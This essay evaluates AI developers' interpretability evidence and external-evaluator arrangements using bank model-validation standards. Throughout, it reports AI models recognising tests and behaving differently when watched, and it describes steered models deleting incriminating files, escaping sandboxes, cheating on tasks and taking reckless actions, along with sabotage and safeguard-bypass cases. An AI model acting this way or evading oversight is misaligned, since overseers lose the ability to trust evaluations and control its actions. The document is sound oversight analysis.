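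SR 11-7 called for developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose, because a validator can't decide how much evidence is enough without one. Anthropic's modest purpose was to find out whether its behavioural tests might make the model look better than it was, and it used the answer to qualify the test results. It still judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems released so far. But its description of the experiment didn't give a rate of misaligned actions that would have delayed the release, so an outsider can't tell how much the result counted in the decision.

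### Do the features mean what their labels say?

The review of conceptual soundness starts with the feature labels. Anthropic singled out four features, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The last responds to discussions on websites where people often write about testing AI. Reading the four together as recognition of a test is plausible, but it is an inference, because none of them is labelled "being tested".

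Anthropic also published the ten features that grew most on each test, so readers can see which ones it didn't choose. On the honeypots, "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first and "Machine-generated text" ninth. Features for word fragments, polite requests and colons in a data format ranked between them. A language model wrote most of the labels, but staff wrote the labels for all four chosen features. They probably took more care than the model would have, but they also knew what they were looking for. A validator could give the texts that activate each feature to people who don't know the hypothesis and see what labels they choose.

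A label can be accurate and still reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. The copies had learned nothing, so their autoencoders should have produced features that nobody could explain.

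To score the features, the researchers had a large language model write an explanation of each one. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Only a control in which every token received fresh random input each time scored around chance.

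Random networks can get such scores because they still carry information about which word they received. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain, but it is not evidence of learning. When the researchers measured how many different words activated each feature, they found that features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not in the random ones.

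The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested a broader result. In the current version, Heap and colleagues criticize the scores, calling them useful but insufficient. They also cite two studies that found differences between trained and random networks. In one, the scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models. Heap and colleagues likewise found a clearer gap in their smaller models.

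Anthropic avoided part of this problem by running the same prompts through an early and a late version of one model. A feature that merely responded to certain words should have changed little between the two. For the honeypots, Anthropic also measured activations on the prompts alone, so the features could not simply have been responding to the model's own written remark that it was in a test.

Anthropic's check on the autoencoder itself was weaker. Anthropic used one autoencoder for several versions of the model, so it confirmed that the autoencoder rebuilt the activations about equally well in each, with about as many active features. But an autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the right features. The 2026 paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7%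 to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

Real models may be easier or harder to analyze than the artificial data, and nobody has a list of their true features to check the results against. If the method missed a similar share of features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic could have found a real sign that the model recognized tests and still have missed most of the features involved.

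### Alternative explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some regions matched by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 tests of noise produce about ten false positives.

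*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model. The researchers randomised its parameters and gave it 300 film reviews. They found correlations between its activations and whether a review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. Probes are harder to deal with because even a random network preserves enough information about the words for a probe to learn from.

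The remedy is to run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, and to count only how far the original result exceeds that one. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made other effects substantially smaller. Partly trained versions of a model can also serve as the comparison, which is roughly how Anthropic used its early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper's more serious warning is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Large networks often have more than one route to the same behaviour. If a researcher blocks one route and another takes over, she will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the route she blocked did nothing. This makes the unchanged result on Anthropic's financial crimes test ambiguous. The model may behave well there even when it doesn't recognise a test, or it may have recognised the test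 in a way the steering didn't affect.

The positive results are ambiguous too:

| Alternative explanation | What Anthropic did about it | What a validator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave | Suppressed ten random features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions | More comparison features, chosen because they are equally active on the same prompts |
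| The directions also carry ethical restraint | Read the labels and prompts, which don't refer to good or bad behaviour | Suppress them on harmful requests that look entirely real, where refusals should not change |
| Steering damages the model's reasoning | Discarded garbled transcripts | Give the steered model ordinary reasoning questions and see if its score falls |

The comparison with random features is the best part of the experiment, but it used only ten. If 26% of all features could provoke misaligned actions, a random choice of ten would miss every one about one time in twenty. Random features are also easy to beat, as they were in FinRegLab's tests of credit models. A harder comparison would use features that respond strongly to the same scenarios but have nothing to do with fakery.

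Anthropic raised the other two explanations itself. It said it couldn't definitively rule out that its directions mixed test recognition with ethical behaviour. It also described a case in which the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when this model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic said one possible explanation was that steering had degraded the model's reasoning. Discarding garbled transcripts doesn't rule this out, because a model can write fluently even when its judgment is impaired.

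Anthropic suggested another explanation when it repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage from the assessment, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, it said that checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model detects attempts at misuse. If so, the same check would also guard against misuse in real use. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests would then make it less cautious than the version customers get, and the experiment would overstate the problem. Anthropic could investigate this by comparing how often the model refuses real and invented requests of the same kind.

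The blog post adds that steering made Opus 4.6 mention being tested less often but had little effect on its unspoken recognition of tests. That is awkward for the whole method, because the purpose of looking inside the model was to learn about this unspoken recognition.

### Sensitivity to data and method

The result of a steering experiment depends heavily on the steering strength. If it is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the model produces nonsense. Anthropic adjusted the strength "ad hoc", aiming for the largest visible effect without serious damage to the output. It used different strengths in different experiments, and it standardised the size of the autoencoder directions but not the size of the directions from pairs of prompts.

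Tuning for the largest effect and picking out the largest of 14 results both bias the result upward. The rate of 8% to 9% misaligned actions is therefore best read as close to the most this method could produce on these prompts. For most directions, the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the effect, since several directions had some, but that does not make the highest figure a good estimate.

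A bank validator who found a setting like this would ask for results across its whole range. Anthropic could report the rate of misaligned actions at five or six strengths, for both the test-related directions and the random ones. If test recognition is responsible, the two curves should separate well before the output deteriorates. Anthropic could also choose the strength using half of the prompts and report the result on the other half.

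The numbers are also small. The highest rate under steering was still below the roughly 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 showed on the same honeypots without steering. Anthropic took some reassurance from this, but nine misaligned actions in 100 is statistically indistinguishable from eleven. The research sabotage test is much more reassuring, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved on it more than 40% of the time.

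An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering than the final version, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic read this as a sign that the final model had improved in ways unrelated to recognising tests. That is reasonable, but the final model might also have come to recognise tests in ways the 14 directions don't cover.

Another weakness of the honeypots is that, as Anthropic wrote, they come from a distribution very similar to the scenarios it used in training. A perfect score on them may partly reflect this similarity, much as a credit model does well on holdout data from the same years as its training data.

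### Benchmarks against simpler methods

Benchmarking a complicated tool means checking whether a simpler one does the same job. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in 2025 with detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts. The team tested the detectors on different kinds of prompts from those used to build them, because a detector in real use will face requests that its developers didn't foresee. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which they found took little compute and were very effective. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

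In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods worked about as well. The researchers did not rule out other uses, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they added that future kinds of autoencoder might be useful even if current ones are not.

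These results count against using autoencoders as detectors when the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They count for less when she doesn't, because she can't train a probe for a property she hasn't thought of. Anthropic used its autoencoder to search for whatever had changed during training. Once the search had suggested test recognition, researchers could study it with simpler tools, such as the four directions from pairs of prompts. Suppressing those directions also reduced how often the model mentioned being tested.

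The cheapest benchmark is to read what the model writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called more than 80% of the honeypots tests in its own responses, so nobody needed an autoencoder to learn that it recognised them. Anthropic also had a method that uses only the model's outputs. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, and Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the new model's scores and an older model's:

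amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α at 0, the amplified model is the same as the new model, and with α at 1 the difference counts double. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its responses, which again suggests growing recognition. The internal methods added evidence about cause. Reading transcripts can show that the model behaves well when it mentions a test, but not whether unspoken recognition affects its behavior when it doesn't mention one.

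One benchmark gave a conflicting result. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model directly to identify tests, it found that the model's ability was not especially high compared with earlier models. Anthropic's explanation was that the model could probably recognise tests from early in this stage of training, and that this recognition later became more prominent in its processing. Anthropic could check this by asking the early version the Institute's questions. If the explanation is right, that version should score about as well as the final one.

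### Outcomes, planted cases and a detector that never missed

To test Anthropic's claim against outcomes, someone would have to observe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves in serious situations it believes are real, and few people can do that.

As the closest available test, Anthropic ran each of the 100 honeypots ten times without steering and checked whether the four features predicted which runs would go wrong. Among runs where the model didn't mention a test, the features did slightly better than chance. Anthropic stressed that the prediction was quite weak and that the features explained only a small part of the variation. It had to use an earlier version of the model because the released one mentioned tests too often to leave enough runs without such mentions. The 1,000 runs also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent observations would, because ten runs of the same prompt have a lot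 in common.

When outcomes are scarce, researchers can also create them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose. They taught it about supposed flaws in the scoring system that developers use to train language models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

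The study had a known right answer, which auditors almost never have. It shows that the methods can work on a hidden objective, but not how often they work, because all four teams examined the same model. It also doesn't isolate the autoencoders' contribution, since successful teams could also search the training data, which an outside reviewer might not have.

An invented example shows how many planted cases a reliable estimate would take. Suppose that a developer builds a probe to detect sabotage by its AI model. It trains the model to commit sabotage in 20 independent cases, and the probe catches all 20. If the probe's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n cases in a row is:

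P(no misses) = (1 − m)^n

If the probe catches all 20 saboteurs, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is at most 13.9%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/20). A probe with that miss rate would still catch all 20 in 5% of such tests.

| Independent cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

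To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer therefore needs 299 cases without a miss. If the probe misses one, the developer needs 473 cases. A trading desk produces 250 outcomes a year just by operating, whereas someone has to construct each sabotage case.

The requirement that test cases be independent makes this harder. If the developer writes 20 scenarios and produces 15 versions of each by changing names and figures, the 300 resulting prompts provide little more information than 20 would. A perfect detection record is also uninformative without a count of false alarms, because a probe that flags everything would catch every act of sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe that monitors 100,000 harmless tasks a day sends 1,000 of them to human reviewers.

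This arithmetic concerns planted cases, and natural ones may look different. Marks and colleagues taught their model its objective partly through documents that described it in plain words. Such training may leave unusually clear features that a labeller can easily name. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might be spread over many features and match no human concept. Developers also tend to plant the kinds of cases they have already imagined, which are the kinds they built their detector to find. Planting more cases cannot correct for this, because the fault lies in which kinds of cases the developer samples.

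Planted cases are still useful for rejecting detectors, because a probe that misses obvious sabotage is unlikely to catch subtle sabotage. The developer can also learn about the gap between performance on planted and natural cases by having several teams plant cases with different training methods and keeping some of those methods secret from the detector's builders. If the probe catches nearly all the cases made with methods the builders knew about but far fewer of the others, it will probably do even worse on natural cases.

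A few natural cases exist. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware that they were transgressive. People can confirm from the transcript that such an action took place, without relying on a probe. A collection of these incidents would be small and would omit unnoticed ones, but it could test a detector on behaviour that no one had planted.

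### Monitoring after the model changes

A finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next, and Anthropic released many more versions in the following year. Suppressing test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. That broadly replicates the 2025 result, although Anthropic ran both experiments. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use and that this had shown "only modest behavioral effects".

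The newest assessment to make such a claim is from November 2026 and covers Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the figures. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs that the model recognized a test are connected to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

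This claim, that recognition shaped a choice in more than two-fifths of the audits, appears stronger than the one from 2025. But cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of recognition's effect on the model's behaviour. Recognition that made the model more polite would count the same as recognition that stopped it from deleting evidence. The judge is also another model to validate, and a reviewer would want to know how often its scores agree with those of people who read the same transcripts.

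The trend since 2025 is hard to follow because the method changed. The 2025 steering experiment measured misaligned actions, while the 2026 score measures how often recognition appears to matter. Anthropic could make the two comparable by running both methods on the same model and reporting both results.

Without an estimate of the effect, other favourable results are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Outputs from Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those from any other recent Claude model.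 Anthropic says this makes the two models' real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The published figures give some reason to doubt that suspicion explains the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored nearly the same on test recognition (36% and 35%), but Opus 5.5 broke out in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The recognition scores and escape rates come from different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive. Steering Mythos 5.2 in the enclosure itself would be a more direct check.

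### Limits on use

A validator could reasonably approve Anthropic's 2025 finding as a warning under SR 11-7's rule for models with too little data to validate, while disclosing the finding's gaps. Several directions produced misaligned actions, while random features produced none, and the effect partly recurred on a later model. This is enough evidence to be suspicious of perfect scores on contrived tests and to spend money on more realistic ones. If the warning is wrong, the main harm is some unnecessary work on tests.

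The nine-percentage-point figure should not be added to the model's rate of misaligned actions as a correction for test recognition, because it depended on the prompts, the direction and the strength of steering. On the financial crimes test it would have been zero. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature would be even less suitable as a live alarm, because the features predicted behaviour poorly without steering.

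A validator should be strictest with reassuring findings. Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had grown during training, but said its experiments were "far from airtight". A hurried reader may remember only that researchers looked inside the model and found no deception. Before relying on that result, a developer would need to know how often the same search finds deception when it is present. Four teams studying one planted objective cannot establish that rate. Until someone measures it, developers should not treat the failure to find such features as a reason to relax any other safeguard.

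Approval should also expire. A bank could keep using a validated model for years if the market stayed roughly the same, but Anthropic's results changed between two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training. Approval of a finding like this should therefore cover only one version of one model, and the steering should be repeated before anyone cites the result for the next version.

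## Independent reviewers of AI developers' safety claims

Anthropic designed the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran them, interpreted them and decided how much they should count when it released the model. Outsiders can read its account and propose harder comparisons, but they can't run those comparisons without access to the model. Effective challenge, as SR 11-7 defined it, needs reviewers with the right incentives, enough competence, and enough influence to get something changed. Five kinds of reviewer could offer some of this to an AI developer:

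| Reviewer | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review team | Nearly everything | The developer | The developer | Whatever managers grant it |
| Paid outside evaluator | What the contract allows | The developer | Often the developer, for anything confidential | None of its own |
| Embedded evaluator, who works inside the company | From a few models and staff to almost what an employee sees | The developer or the evaluator | Usually the evaluator, subject to redactions | None of its own |
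| Statutory auditor, whom the law obliges a company to hire | What the law secures | Normally the developer | Depends on the law | Only if the law provides it |
| Government institute | What the developer agrees to provide | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | None under a voluntary agreement |

### Incentives and who pays

SR 11-7 accepted validators who were bank employees, provided they had no stake in whether the model passed. That condition is harder to meet at an AI developer. A bank's validators lose nothing if one of its hundreds of models fails validation, whereas an AI developer may earn most of its revenue from a few models, so a delayed release can affect the value of every employee's shares.

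Internal reviewers have the best access. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published an internal review of their argument alongside one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said in a later risk report that its internal Stress-Testing Team could read the passages redacted from the public version, and that Anthropic would ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors in a long document, but it can't be an independent check on an argument that Claude models are safe.

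Outside firms have different conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for Accenture's work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

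Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, so payment alone doesn't make a review worthless. But accountants can lose their licences and must follow professional rules about conflicts of interest, while little except reputation constrains an AI evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes, as a partial remedy, that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on one client, but it may still hope to sell more projects based on Claude. Nonprofits that fund their own work avoid this conflict, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with some of them.

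A nonprofit can still be too close to the people it reviews. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself.

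Those rules would also exclude many competent reviewers, because the field is small. METR's record is a better answer to the concern about capture. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. A captured reviewer would be very unlikely to publish that, although it is weaker evidence of what METR would do if its verdict could delay a product.

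### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

The latest report titled "sabotage risk report" that METR has reviewed covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that an AI system's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the report, Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models, and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

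Anthropic sent METR a draft report on 11 February 2026, and METR returned its review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR revised the review. METR (2026) published both versions of the review in March and recommended the first, which assessed the original draft. Publishing both was a good decision because readers can see what the reviewer objected to before the developer responded.

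METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes METR's access in full. A small METR team read the report with its five redacted passages, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. The team asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which took several rounds of messages in a shared Slack channel. METR also drew on its own tests of the model's behaviour. Its list of evidence includes no recordings of the model's activations and no interpretability experiments of its own.

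METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections to the reasoning. One was that Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour might not be sensitive enough. METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It had recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that it had not checked the two models the same way.

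The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three initially called this likely and two thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final count was zero. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but was very uncertain how much this mattered.

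The assessment of Anthropic's four general claims shows how METR dealt with interpretability:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its assessment, which included interpretability investigations, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
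| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits, together with Anthropic's safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

The second claim is only that Anthropic looked and found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on the third claim, that the search would have found something if it had been there, and METR was uncertain about that. METR did not judge the interpretability evidence separately, and none of its objections concerns a particular feature, probe or steering experiment, so its agreement with the second claim does not validate Anthropic's interpretability methods.

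METR raised the related problem that Anthropic had not said what kind or frequency of misaligned behaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, nobody can say what result would have changed the conclusion. METR classed this as a minor issue, which seems lenient.

METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections in response to the revised report. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had assumed in a central argument that misalignment arises mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for successful actions, when it could also arise in earlier training. METR's list of withdrawn objections doesn't show how Anthropic met each one, for example by supplying better evidence or by deleting the disputed claim.

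Anthropic's private answers also changed METR's review. Anthropic told METR that there were methodological flaws in an experiment on how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and that the published result was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A bank's validator who found a spreadsheet mistake would likewise have trusted the affected result less and expected more errors elsewhere.

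METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, instead of 10%. It recommended setting aside some alignment tests that nobody could use while improving a model, just as a back-test uses data that were not used to develop the model. These changes to how Anthropic tests and uses its models would be closer to what SR 11-7 counted as influence than edits to a report, but METR could not require them.

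METR also could not have delayed the release of Opus 4.6, because customers already had the model. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Relying on that record is reasonable as outcomes analysis, but no reviewer can have such evidence before a release.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication but didn't use it. The only redaction was a rewording that revealed less about how training had changed between two models. METR judged that disclosing the redacted parts of Anthropic's own report would not have improved public understanding much. Readers have to trust that judgment, which is easier because METR was willing to criticise other parts of the report.

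METR's access has improved since then, though not steadily. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic again held a veto, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, was part of an assessment with extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether any finding depended on it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That disagreement could matter more than any in the March review, because a developer sets such a threshold to know when to take more care.

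### The September pledges and the November contracts

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and he immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. In the passage that Gyges quotes, the evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how developers train them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September.

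Neither pledge set a minimum for what evaluators could publish, though Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, on 5 October, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

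Ten days later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture. With that access, a METR researcher could in principle repeat a steering experiment using harder comparison features, but nothing in the announcement requires this.

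OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, talking mainly to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment still to be agreed |
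| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training, using interpretability tools | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said that conversations with employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors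 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Goodfire is the assessor most relevant to interpretability claims, but its role is the least like a validator's. It will help OpenAI debug its models and improve their alignment, which is development work. According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire has said it will publish some of its work. But it will produce interpretability claims about OpenAI's models, and under SR 11-7's standard somebody else would have to validate them, however good its work is.

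Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Evaluators could take valuable methods to a rival, and Reuters reports that developers have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Secrecy is a particular obstacle for interpretability, because reviewers may need the activations and training data that developers least want to share.

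Apollo's terms are a workable compromise on redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms for interviews are weaker, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report that it declined.

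### Who could hold up a release

Government institutes have public money and technical staff, but their access also depends on the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model after six hours of expert work. This prompted OpenAI to make a correction, which it said fixed the problem. The institute did not have enough influence to make OpenAI wait while it checked the correction, and it could not properly test whether the final version worked.

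Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that appoints some of the company's directors, was authorised to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Interpretability evidence could be part of the monitoring or the assessment, but the pledge as NPR reports it doesn't require any. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord,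 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

State legislation could make outside review compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, but a registry doesn't determine what an audit examines. An audit would cover an interpretability claim only if the claim supported something the auditor had to examine. Suppose a developer releases a model partly because it found no features related to deception. An auditor who examines the reasons for the release has to ask how often that search would miss deception, but one who checks only that the developer followed its written procedure can complete the audit without asking.

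Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready for such audits. She argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She would rather the evidence be made public so that the field can develop standards. Her argument is strong against certificates of safety but weaker against audits of narrow claims, because a reviewer doesn't need a general theory of AI risk to find, for example, that ten random features were too few for a comparison.

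### What AI governance has borrowed from banks

The term "effective challenge" already appears in AI policy, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's playbook for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The playbook describes a culture in which experts question important design decisions and have the authority and stature to get them changed. It suggests this partly for organisations too small to have separate teams for development, risk management and audit. Like SR 11-7, the playbook emphasises influence, but a culture is harder to check than a list of models that were changed after an objection.

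In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett applies the division into three teams to AI developers. The first line is the researchers and product teams who build a system and manage its risks. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. For an interpretability claim, the first line would run the steering experiment, the second would look for other explanations of the result, and the third would check whether anyone had acted on the second line's objections.

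In a separate paper on internal audit, Schuett argued that auditors could give a developer's board a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the ability of the individual auditors. JPMorgan's Model Review Group had a separate reporting line in 2012, but this did not ensure effective review.

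Amodei's September proposal borrowed more directly from bank supervision, citing supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. One objection is that six METR staff are far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

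An investigation earlier in 2026 supports him. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days on site. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers themselves wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

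More staff would help, but expertise outside the laboratories is scarce and developers can usually pay more for it. Embedded evaluators can accomplish more by thoroughly testing the few claims a release most depends on. Developers could also do more of the preparation, for example by publishing the comparison features and steering strengths they tried. Like bank examiners who sample validation reports, evaluators who test only some claims will miss problems outside their sample.

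Gyges's more basic objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can lower its ratings or seek a formal order. No American regulator has comparable access to AI developers, and a private evaluator can't replace one. But embedded evaluators can publish, which bank examiners could not, so METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic while the model is still in use.

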